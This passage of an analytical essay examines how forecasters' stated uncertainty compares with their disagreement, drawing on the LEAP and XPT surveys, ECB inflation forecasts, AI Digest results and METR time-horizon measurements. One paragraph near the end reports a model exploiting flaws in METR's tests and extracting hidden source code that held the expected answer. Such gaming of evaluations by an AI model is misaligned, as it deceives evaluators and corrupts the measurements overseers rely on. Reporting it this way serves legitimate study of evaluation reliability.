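Suppose one forecaster's distribution for the arrival of a technology has a mean of 2030 and another's has a mean of 2040, each with a standard deviation of 6 years. *W* is 36 squared years and *D* is 25, so the pool's variance is 61 and its standard deviation is 7.8 years. If both forecasters moved their means to 2035 and kept their standard deviations, *D* would be zero and the pool's standard deviation would be 6 years.

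On a yes-or-no question, a probability *p* implies a stated variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For the earlier forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80%, *W* is 0.153 and *D* is 0.087. Their sum is 0.24, the variance implied by the pool's forecast of 40%.

### LEAP's split

Murphy and colleagues get variances from LEAP's quartiles by fitting a distribution to each respondent's three numbers. They use a beta distribution for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit. They choose each distribution's two parameters so that its quartiles are as close as possible to the respondent's, then apply the law of total variance to the pool of all the distributions.

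Across all the questions that asked for quantiles, *W* made up 49% of the variance of the experts' pool and *D* made up 51%. For the public, *W* made up 37% and *D* made up 63%. Murphy and colleagues use these figures to describe how uncertain people are and how much they disagree. They draw no conclusion about calibration, which they plan to compare as questions resolve, but the definitions alone allow a partial check.

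### A test that needs no outcomes

A stated variance is the squared error that a forecaster expects. Stated variances are right on average if, over many questions, the forecasters' average squared error equals *W*. By the variance identity, the average squared error is also the squared error of the mean forecast plus *D*. If *S* is the expected squared error of the mean forecast, then

*W* = *S* + *D*, so *S* = *W* − *D*.

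Knüppel and Krüger (2021) derive the same equation in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*. A squared error can't be negative, so if the stated variances are right, *W* can't average less than *D* over many questions. If *W* does average less than *D*, the panel is overconfident, meaning its members' distributions are too narrow on average.

A panel can pass this test and still be badly overconfident. If *W* equals *D*, the stated variances are right only if the mean forecast is exactly right on every question. Suppose a panel passes with a *W* of 30 squared points and a *D* of 20. The difference of 10 squared points implies that the mean forecast typically misses by about 3 points. If it in fact misses by 10 points, the forecasters' average squared error is 120, four times what they stated.

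The same figures give a value of ρ through the earlier relation *V* = *D*/(1 − ρ). If the stated variances are right, *V* equals *W*, so for a large panel ρ is 1 − *D*/*W*.

### Work hours and new drugs

One LEAP question asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist. The experts' pooled forecast for 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so its variance is 484 squared points, of which *W* is 53% (about 257) and *D* is 47% (about 228). The experts' stated uncertainty implies that one expert's forecast will typically miss by 16 points. Their disagreement alone guarantees a typical error of at least 15. Subtracting *D* from *W* leaves 29 squared points for the error of the mean, so if the stated uncertainty were right, the mean should typically miss by only about 5 points.

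The implied ρ is 0.11, which means that averaging the experts' forecasts would remove almost all of their error. That would be surprising, because the experts read the same research and watch the same products spread.

The experts also forecast the figure for 2025. The pool of those forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and *W* made up 65% of its variance, so the implied ρ is 0.46. Between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts, *D* grows about twentyfold but *W* only twelvefold, so ρ falls to 0.11. Since ρ would normally rise with the horizon, this drop suggests that the experts didn't widen their ranges enough for the later date.

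The experts forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2027, *W* is 41% of the pool's variance and *D* is 59%, so the implied squared error of the mean is −18% of that variance, which is impossible. Even if the mean turned out to be exactly right, the experts' average squared error would be 44% larger than they stated. Their stated standard deviations would have to be at least 20% larger to match it.

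| Question | Group | *W* | *D* | *W* − *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2025 | Experts | 65% | 35% | +30% |
| The same, 2030 | Experts | 53% | 47% | +6% |
| Autonomous share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Experts | 53% | 47% | +6% |
| The same | Superforecasters | 52% | 48% | +4% |
| The same | Public | 34% | 66% | −32% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales, 2027 | Experts | 41% | 59% | −18% |
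| The same, 2030 | Experts | 41% | 59% | −18% |
| The same, 2040 | Experts | 48% | 52% | −4% |
| Average of all quantile questions | Experts | 49% | 51% | −2% |
| Average of all quantile questions | Public | 37% | 63% | −26% |

All figures are shares of the pool's variance. Taken at face value, the averages in the last two rows mean that the experts' standard deviations were at least 2% too small and the public's at least 30% too small. These minimums assume that the mean forecast was perfect. If half of the experts' squared error were shared, their standard deviations would have to be 44% larger.

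### How far the test can be trusted

On one question, *D* can exceed *W* even if everyone is calibrated. In the hidden die example, Alice learns only whether it shows 6, Bob learns only whether it shows 5, and both forecast the chance of a 5 or 6. If it shows 5, Alice says 20% and Bob says 100%, so *W* is 0.08 and *D* is 0.16. If it shows 1 to 4, both say 20%, so *W* is 0.16 and *D* is zero. Over all rolls, *W* averages 0.133 and *D* averages 0.053. The difference, 0.08, is the error of their mean forecast, as the equation requires. The drugs question alone therefore can't show whether the experts are calibrated.

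Adding questions helps only if they are reasonably independent, but LEAP's questions about work hours, taxis and drugs all depend partly on how fast AI improves. If Alice and Bob answered ten questions that all depended on the same roll of the die, there would be a one-in-three chance that *D* exceeded *W* on all ten.

The 49% and 51% are also averages of shares, while the test compares average variances. Suppose *W* and *D* are 60 and 40 on one question and 4 and 6 on another. *W*'s share is 60% on the first and 40% on the second, so its average of 50% suggests a tie. But *W* adds up to 64 and *D* to 46, so the panel clearly passes the test. The advantage of shares is that they can be averaged across questions with different units, such as percentages and billions of dollars of investment.

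The fitted curves matter more, because half of each person's probability lies outside their quartiles, where LEAP has no answers, and the variance depends heavily on how far that half extends. Suppose someone gives 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the quartiles for a date. A normal curve with those quartiles has a standard deviation of 14.8 years. A Laplace curve with the same quartiles, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has a standard deviation of 20.4 years and almost twice the variance. A similar increase in *W* would reverse the result for drugs, and even the average result for the public. *D* could change too, because the choice of curve also affects the mean of a lopsided distribution. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues also report simpler measures of variation.

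Those measures support the same conclusion as the fitted curves. For each question, one can compare the interquartile range of the experts' medians with the gap between the typical lower and upper quartiles that individual experts gave.

| Question | Group | Middle half of the medians | Typical stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | Experts | 9% to 30% | 9% to 28% |
| Autonomous share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Experts | 10% to 40% | 8% to 35% |
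| The same | Superforecasters | 3% to 25% | 4% to 20% |
| The same | Public | 5% to 29% | 5% to 20% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales, 2040 | Experts | 10% to 50% | 10% to 43% |

If all the distributions were normal and equally wide, a panel would pass the test when the stated range was at least as wide as the middle half of the medians. The stated range is narrower in all five rows. The comparison is rough because some individuals state much wider ranges than others, which raises *W* more than it changes the typical range.

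A researcher who had every person's quartiles would not need the assumption about tails. The range between a calibrated forecaster's quartiles contains the outcome half the time, so on average half of a calibrated panel's ranges must contain it. Suppose five experts give ranges of 1–3%, 2–5%, 8–15%, 20–30% and 25–40%. No value lies in more than two of these ranges, so at most 40% of them can contain the outcome. If this maximum share averaged less than 50% over many independent questions, the panel would be overconfident.

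Even then, a few people might be responsible for the failure. Suppose 95 of 100 experts each give a mean of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other five each give a mean of 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. *W* is about 9 squared points and *D* is about 69, so the panel fails the test by a wide margin. If the outcome is 2%, almost all of the squared error comes from the five. The test uses the average stated variance, so it doesn't show whether a typical member is well calibrated.

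Yes-or-no questions don't require fitted curves, and wide disagreement on them is easier to reconcile with calibration. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. If a panel's answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, *D* is 0.083 and *W* is 0.167, so the panel passes easily. If the mean answer is 50%, *D* exceeds *W* only when the standard deviation of the answers is above 35 points, which requires many people to be nearly certain in opposite directions.

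The experts' average split is close to even and depends heavily on the fitted tails, so it doesn't show that they are overconfident. It does show that their stated uncertainty allows for little error in the mean forecast. If the consensus regularly misses by a wide margin on such questions, the experts' ranges were too narrow.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

A linear pool has a variance of *W* + *D*, but if the individual variances are right, the expected squared error of its mean is only *W* − *D*. Knüppel and Krüger conclude that pooling such forecasts overstates the variance by twice the expected disagreement.

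In their example, the outcome is the sum of three independent random amounts, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One forecaster sees only the first amount, another sees only the second, and nobody sees the third. Each correctly uses the amount they see as their mean and states a variance of 2 for the two amounts they don't see. The average of their means includes half of each visible amount, so it misses the other halves and all of the third amount. Its expected squared error is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5. *D* averages 0.5, so the pool's variance averages 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is 1 too high.

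The extra width also doesn't help identify the questions on which the average will do badly. If the amounts are normally distributed, the size of the disagreement depends on the difference between the two visible amounts, the error of the average depends on their sum, and the difference and sum are independent. Knüppel and Krüger prove more generally that disagreement and the squared error of the combined forecast are uncorrelated, but their proof requires strict conditions, including normal distributions and the best possible weights.

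They suggest centering every distribution on the group's mean before averaging, which removes *D* from the pool's variance. If the individual variances are right, this "centered linear pool" is still too wide, but by *D* instead of 2*D*. They compared the two methods on forecasts of US inflation from 1976 to 2018, combining a survey-based model with a purely statistical one. The centered pool had a significantly better log score for forecasts three to five quarters ahead, and there was no significant difference at shorter horizons. Both models' forecast distributions were already too wide before pooling, so the comparison favored a narrower pool.

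The result holds only if individual variances are right, so it is compatible with a panel like LEAP's being overconfident. If individuals' distributions are too narrow, the width that disagreement adds to the pool offsets some of that narrowness. Knüppel and Krüger note that the pool's excess width then shrinks, and that the pool can even be too narrow.

If the experts' stated uncertainty in the work-hours forecasts is right, the mean forecast should miss by about 5 points, and the pool's standard deviation of 22 points is four times too large. If the mean typically misses by 22 points, the pool has the right width, but one expert's typical error would be about 27 points, not the 16 that the experts stated. Users can't tell from the pool's shape which case is closer to the truth.

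### The same split in inflation forecasts

The variance splits quite differently among economic forecasters, who work in a settled field. Each quarter, the European Central Bank asks about forty professional forecasters for a probability distribution of euro-area inflation one year ahead. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, analysed 110 rounds of the survey from 1999 to mid-2026. When the average forecast is at the Bank's 2% target, *W* is 0.383 of a total variance of 0.420 squared percentage points, or about nine-tenths. If those variances were right, the mean forecast would typically miss by about 0.6 percentage points, and ρ would be 0.90.

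The split changes when forecasters expect inflation above the target. Vansteenberghe estimates that for each additional point of expected inflation, *W* rises by 0.86 and *D* by 1.03. These figures follow from the fitted lines:

| Average forecast of inflation | *W* | *D* | *W*'s share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.38 | 0.04 | 91% |
| 3% | 1.24 | 1.07 | 54% |
| 4% | 2.09 | 2.09 | 50% |
| 5% | 2.95 | 3.12 | 49% |

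At 5%, the split is the same as LEAP's average for experts. The figures for high inflation are approximate because they rely on the surge of 2022 and 2023, when forecasters put much of their probability in the survey's open-ended top range. The difference between the two slopes is also small compared with their uncertainty.

The pattern may arise because the inflation target gives forecasters a common value to centre their forecasts on. When they expect inflation to return to the target, they agree closely but still allow for surprises. When it is far above the target, each forecaster has to judge how fast inflation will fall. Forecasters of AI adoption have no announced target and only a few years of data, so they are more like inflation forecasters in 2022 than in a calm year.

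A high share for *W* does not prove that forecasters are calibrated either. Vansteenberghe compares the survey with the actual variability of inflation and finds that, as expected inflation rises above the target, forecasters widen their distributions by only half to two-thirds as much as outcomes justify.

### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

The split into *W* and *D* doesn't show what forecasters disagree about. Two economists may expect different growth rates because one expects faster progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to affect the economy differently. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance further to separate these possibilities, using a survey of economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public.

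Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for economic outcomes, first unconditionally and then assuming rapid progress. A person's unconditional distribution should be a weighted mixture of what they expect with and without rapid progress, so the researchers could calculate each person's implied mean and variance for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They dropped answers that implied a negative variance, which made up between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question.

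Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two hypothetical forecasters of economic growth. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both state standard deviations of 0.9 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.6 without it.

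| Source of variance | Two-forecaster example | Economists' forecasts of 2030 GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% |

The last row is the variance of the forecasters' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the squared gap between the pool's mean growth with and without it. In the example, the probabilities of 40% and 10% have a variance of 0.0225, and the pool's mean growth is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it. Multiplying 0.0225 by the square of the 5.36-point gap gives 0.65, or 11% of the total variance of 6.05. The two hypothetical forecasters disagree mostly about AI, because they expect it to make a large difference to growth.

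The real economists expected a much smaller difference. Their median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% with rapid progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Since rapid progress adds only about a point of growth, this 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. But assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the economists expected growth of 2.9% or less, and a quarter expected 4.5% or more. Disagreement within scenarios was about fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario would happen.

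Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." They acknowledge that their scenarios combine many abilities. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress may have different AI systems in mind, and the method would count any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. The written explanations suggest that this happened only to a limited extent, since people who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

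Merging the slow and moderate scenarios could also hide some disagreement about AI, but not much. The economists differed widely on the chance of slow progress, with quartiles of 16.8% and 60%, but their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%. If the answers were roughly normally distributed, the hidden disagreement would contribute about 2% of the total variance, compared with the 16.1% that the researchers attribute to disagreement within scenarios.

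The finding applies to economists who mostly expect AI to have modest effects on growth. Karger and colleagues say their sample may not include the most extreme views about rapid progress. Adding people who expect AI to bring growth of 20% or 30% a year would widen the gap between the scenarios and make disagreement about AI more important, as in the two-forecaster example.

These economists also pass the test of *W* against *D*. Their uncertainty within scenarios makes up 78.7% of the pool's variance, so *W* is at least that large and *D* is at most 21.3%. The pool's standard deviation is 1.49 points of growth, so if their stated uncertainty is right, the mean forecast should typically miss by at least 1.1 points. They therefore allow for a much larger error in their consensus than LEAP's experts do. Some of their agreement may come from the survey, which prominently displayed past growth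 rates. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on those rates.

Economists agreed less about the share of adults who will be in the labor force in 2050, with disagreement within scenarios accounting for 39.7% of the variance in their forecasts and individual uncertainty within scenarios for 56.7%. Among the survey's AI experts, disagreement accounted for 62% and individual uncertainty for 34%. By the same reasoning as for LEAP, a panel that regularly produced splits like the AI experts' would be overconfident.

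If the economists all learned today whether AI progress would be rapid, nearly all of the disagreement among their growth forecasts would remain, and so would the minimum error that it guarantees.

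## Resolved AI questions: the guaranteed minimum against the actual error

Once a question resolves, we can compare the guaranteed minimum with the error forecasters made. Published results often give only one central forecast per group, so for several of the questions below we measure spread as the gap between the groups' forecasts. This leaves out disagreement within each group, so it understates the minimum error for individual forecasters.

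### Two groups on the same side of the outcome

In 2022 the XPT's participants forecast how well AI would score on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They also forecast the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual result. If we read each probability as the chance of a result at least that good, or at least that early, we can score it as a yes-or-no forecast.

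| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Minimum from disagreement alone | Full guaranteed minimum | Actual average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.89 |

The fourth column is the variance of the two groups' forecasts. The fifth is the average Brier score the groups would have had if the event hadn't happened. On the Olympiad question, the two forecasts lie about 3 points on either side of their mean of 5.45%, so disagreement guarantees an average Brier score of at least 0.001. The other 0.89 of the actual score is the squared error of the mean. Across the four questions, disagreement accounts for less than 1% of the average score of 0.70.

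Individual participants disagreed more than the groups did, but their disagreement can't explain much of the Olympiad error either. For a given mean probability *M*, the variance is at most *M*(1 − *M*), which it reaches when everyone says either 0% or 100%. If the event happens, the average Brier score in that extreme case is 1 − *M*, so disagreement makes up at most a fraction *M* of the score. If the participants' mean was about 5%, at least 95% of their average Brier score came from the squared error of that mean.

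These scores need a different benchmark from usual because the result determined which event we scored. Before the outcome is known, a calibrated forecaster's probability for "at least the result that occurs" is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which gives an average Brier score of one third. The superforecasters averaged 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both did much worse than we would expect from calibrated forecasters, though bad luck could have a large effect on an average over four related questions.

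On the XPT's climate questions, the superforecasters and experts both made large errors in the other direction. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The one-dollar gap between the forecasts guaranteed an average absolute error of at least $0.50, but the groups missed by $3.00 and $4.00, an average of $3.50. The minimum mean squared error was 0.25, and the actual mean squared error was 12.5, fifty times as large.

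Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. They forecast 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Given the gap between the forecasts, their average error had to be at least 0.14 million tonnes, and it was 0.45 million. On all six questions, the outcome fell outside the interval between the two groups' central forecasts.

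### Averages, trend lines and earlier tournaments

Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Averaging removes only the errors that forecasters don't share, so those errors must have been substantial across the full set. On the AI questions, both groups erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could do little to reduce the error.

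Individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the algorithms' success to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmarks fit neither description, and the no-change algorithm must have done badly on them, since scores rose further than either group expected. The overall ranking combines questions about nuclear weapons, energy and AI, so it is a poor guide to which method works best for AI.

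Forecasters had already underestimated progress on two of the same benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for June 2022 from Hypermind, a forecasting company. The consensus for MATH was about 13%, but the best model reached about 50%. For MMLU the consensus was 57% and the result was 67.5%. The consensus missed by less than five points on an image benchmark and a video benchmark, once too high and once too low. Steinhardt published the results in the summer of 2022, while the XPT was running, but its participants still underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

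A larger set of questions came from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. It used the platform's combined forecasts, so it measured their error but not the spread among forecasters. Across all the questions, the combined forecasts showed no sign of bias in either direction. But they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, though this could be due to chance.

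The forecasters had at least two biases that roughly cancelled out, so the pooled result alone showed none. Prieto doubts that all the measures tracked AI progress. One, for instance, used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

The combined forecasts only narrowly beat a uniform distribution over the possible answers. Their average log score relative to that distribution was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on the platform. When the forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. Outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median would fall below the 10th percentile.

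Prieto also found no relation between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100. The shared-error model predicts this when most of the error is shared, because extra forecasters reduce only individual error. Prieto gives the same explanation, that adding forecasters had probably stopped improving accuracy before there were 25.

### A median that was often close

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked its readers to forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

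| Question | Value shown when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
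| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points too high |

These medians were much more accurate on benchmarks than the XPT groups' forecasts. Two of the five were almost exactly right, and one was too high. Part of the difference may be that these questions covered only a year, whereas the XPT's covered two or more. The respondents were also unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

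The median forecast for RE-Bench was close to the outcome, but some individual errors were large. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert. The outcome was 1.13, and the median missed it by only 0.03. Some people forecast less than 0.9, while others forecast more than 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates to be the highest score possible. Any two people from these opposite ends were more than 0.92 apart, so their average absolute error had to be more than 0.46. Because the outcome lay between their forecasts, their average error was exactly the guaranteed minimum, which is half the distance between the forecasts.

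The XPT's Olympiad question shows the reverse. The forecasters disagreed little, so the guaranteed minimum error was almost zero, but the actual error was very large. Anyone looking only at the spread of forecasts would have expected the larger error on the other question.

The larger misses in the AI Digest survey seem to have had common causes. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Respondents who wrote about revenue often expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

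The survey's baseline introduced an error shared by every revenue forecaster who started from it. The baseline of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the three companies' true total at the end of the year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. By that estimate, the outdated baseline explains about 40% of the miss.

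On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the baseline probably made people disagree. The survey's organisers updated the baseline several weeks after the survey opened, because a newer model had scored 71.7%. Some people who gave low forecasts still reasoned from the earlier baseline of 55%.

The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

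Even the benchmark outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

### The Millennium Prize question

Unlike the XPT summary, LEAP's results for its question about the Millennium Prize Problems show the spread between individuals. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of the problems was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and a quarter said 50% or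 more.

On 20 November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The proof was produced with the company's AI. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge posted it online in a formal language that computers can check, instead of writing a conventional paper. The next day, News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reported that the communities that maintain the language, Lean, and its mathematics library had checked the proof and expressed full confidence in it.

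The proof doesn't automatically resolve LEAP's question. The wording that Murphy and colleagues print requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI." If there are no credible reports by the specified date, the answer is No.

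The Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't confirmed a solution by early December 2026. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but the institute expects an arduous journey to the rigorous human understanding it requires. It defends its unhurried evaluation of solutions and says the principles behind its rules still hold, even though it wrote the rules when computer verification was much less developed.

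Those rules make a prize by the end of 2027 practically impossible. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, explains them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Even if the two years had started on the day of Alpöge's announcement, they would not end until November 2028. The process took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has completed it.

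LEAP's wording refers to a report that a solution has been found, not the award of a prize, so the institute could in principle satisfy it sooner. But Mayland, like many of the experts with low forecasts, took "solved" to mean that the institute's conditions had been met. On that reading, Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The grade for 2027 therefore depends almost entirely on how the question resolves:

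| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Brier score if it resolves Yes | Brier score if it resolves No |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

If LEAP had asked only whether AI would help to prove one of the conjectures by the end of 2027, the answer would already be Yes and the 2% forecast would have a very large error. Under the actual wording, its error may turn out to be close to zero. Some of the experts who gave low probabilities were forecasting the institute's timetable and some were forecasting progress in mathematics, so part of their disagreement with experts who gave higher probabilities was about what the question meant.

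The institute has time to reach a decision on the 2030 question, and the quartiles of the forecasts limit how well the panel can do. If the question resolves No, the experts' average Brier score will be at least 0.075, because half of them said 20% or more and half of those said 50% or more. If it resolves Yes, the average will be between 0.425 and 0.675, about six to nine times that minimum. An average error of at least 0.075 was therefore guaranteed on the day the forecasts came in. Disagreement accounts for at least 0.022 of the average score in either case, because any set of forecasts with this median and these quartiles has at least that much variance.

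The experts' written reasons help explain the spread. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the statement or discounted it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or thought that language models couldn't produce the new concepts required. Mayland was surprised that the median for 2030 was only 20% and suspected that some people had never seen the DeepMind statement. The experts seem to have disagreed partly because they knew different things and partly because they judged the same facts differently.

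Forecasters on Metaculus were divided too. They gave a median chance of 40% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, with a range of 20% to 65%. Their combined forecast on *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. This second question also sets a much stricter test. The AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician found with an AI's help may not count.

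### Forecasting a measurement that keeps changing

In spring 2026 LEAP asked for the longest "80% time horizon" any AI model would reach by the end of the year. METR, which publishes this measure, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long human experts take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

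The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. All three groups had expected the record to at least double by the end of the year, but it doubled before some panelists had answered.

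The three medians are within half an hour of one another, so the guaranteed minimum for their average absolute error is only ten minutes, which would occur if the final figure were 3.4 hours. METR's later publications make such a low figure unlikely. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the existing trend.

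Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original data. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that rate from 3.1 hours in early May, it would be about 12 hours by the end of December. The three medians would then have missed by an average of 8.7 hours, more than fifty times their guaranteed minimum. This is an extrapolation, not a measured result, but it indicates how far three groups that differ by half an hour may be from the outcome.

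LEAP also asked when a model would first reach 80% success on tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These medians guarantee an average error of at least three years. On the same four-month trend, a model would reach eight hours in late October 2026, and the average error would be between five and six years. The groups disagreed much more about the date of this milestone than about the level at the end of the year, but both sets of forecasts could be wrong on that trend.

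METR's measurement choices can shift a result by more than the gap between the groups. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% change to a 3.1-hour result would be 37 minutes, more than the half hour that separates the three medians. METR (2026) explains that results become more sensitive to measurement choices as models solve more of the available tasks.

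Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts.

METR revised the measure again on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The new version includes tasks that take humans far longer than the old ones did, and more open-ended work. The models were weaker on the open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The final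 error of LEAP's forecasts will depend in part on whether the question is resolved using the old tasks or the new ones, a choice that no panelist could have anticipated in April.

### Whether more disagreement meant more error

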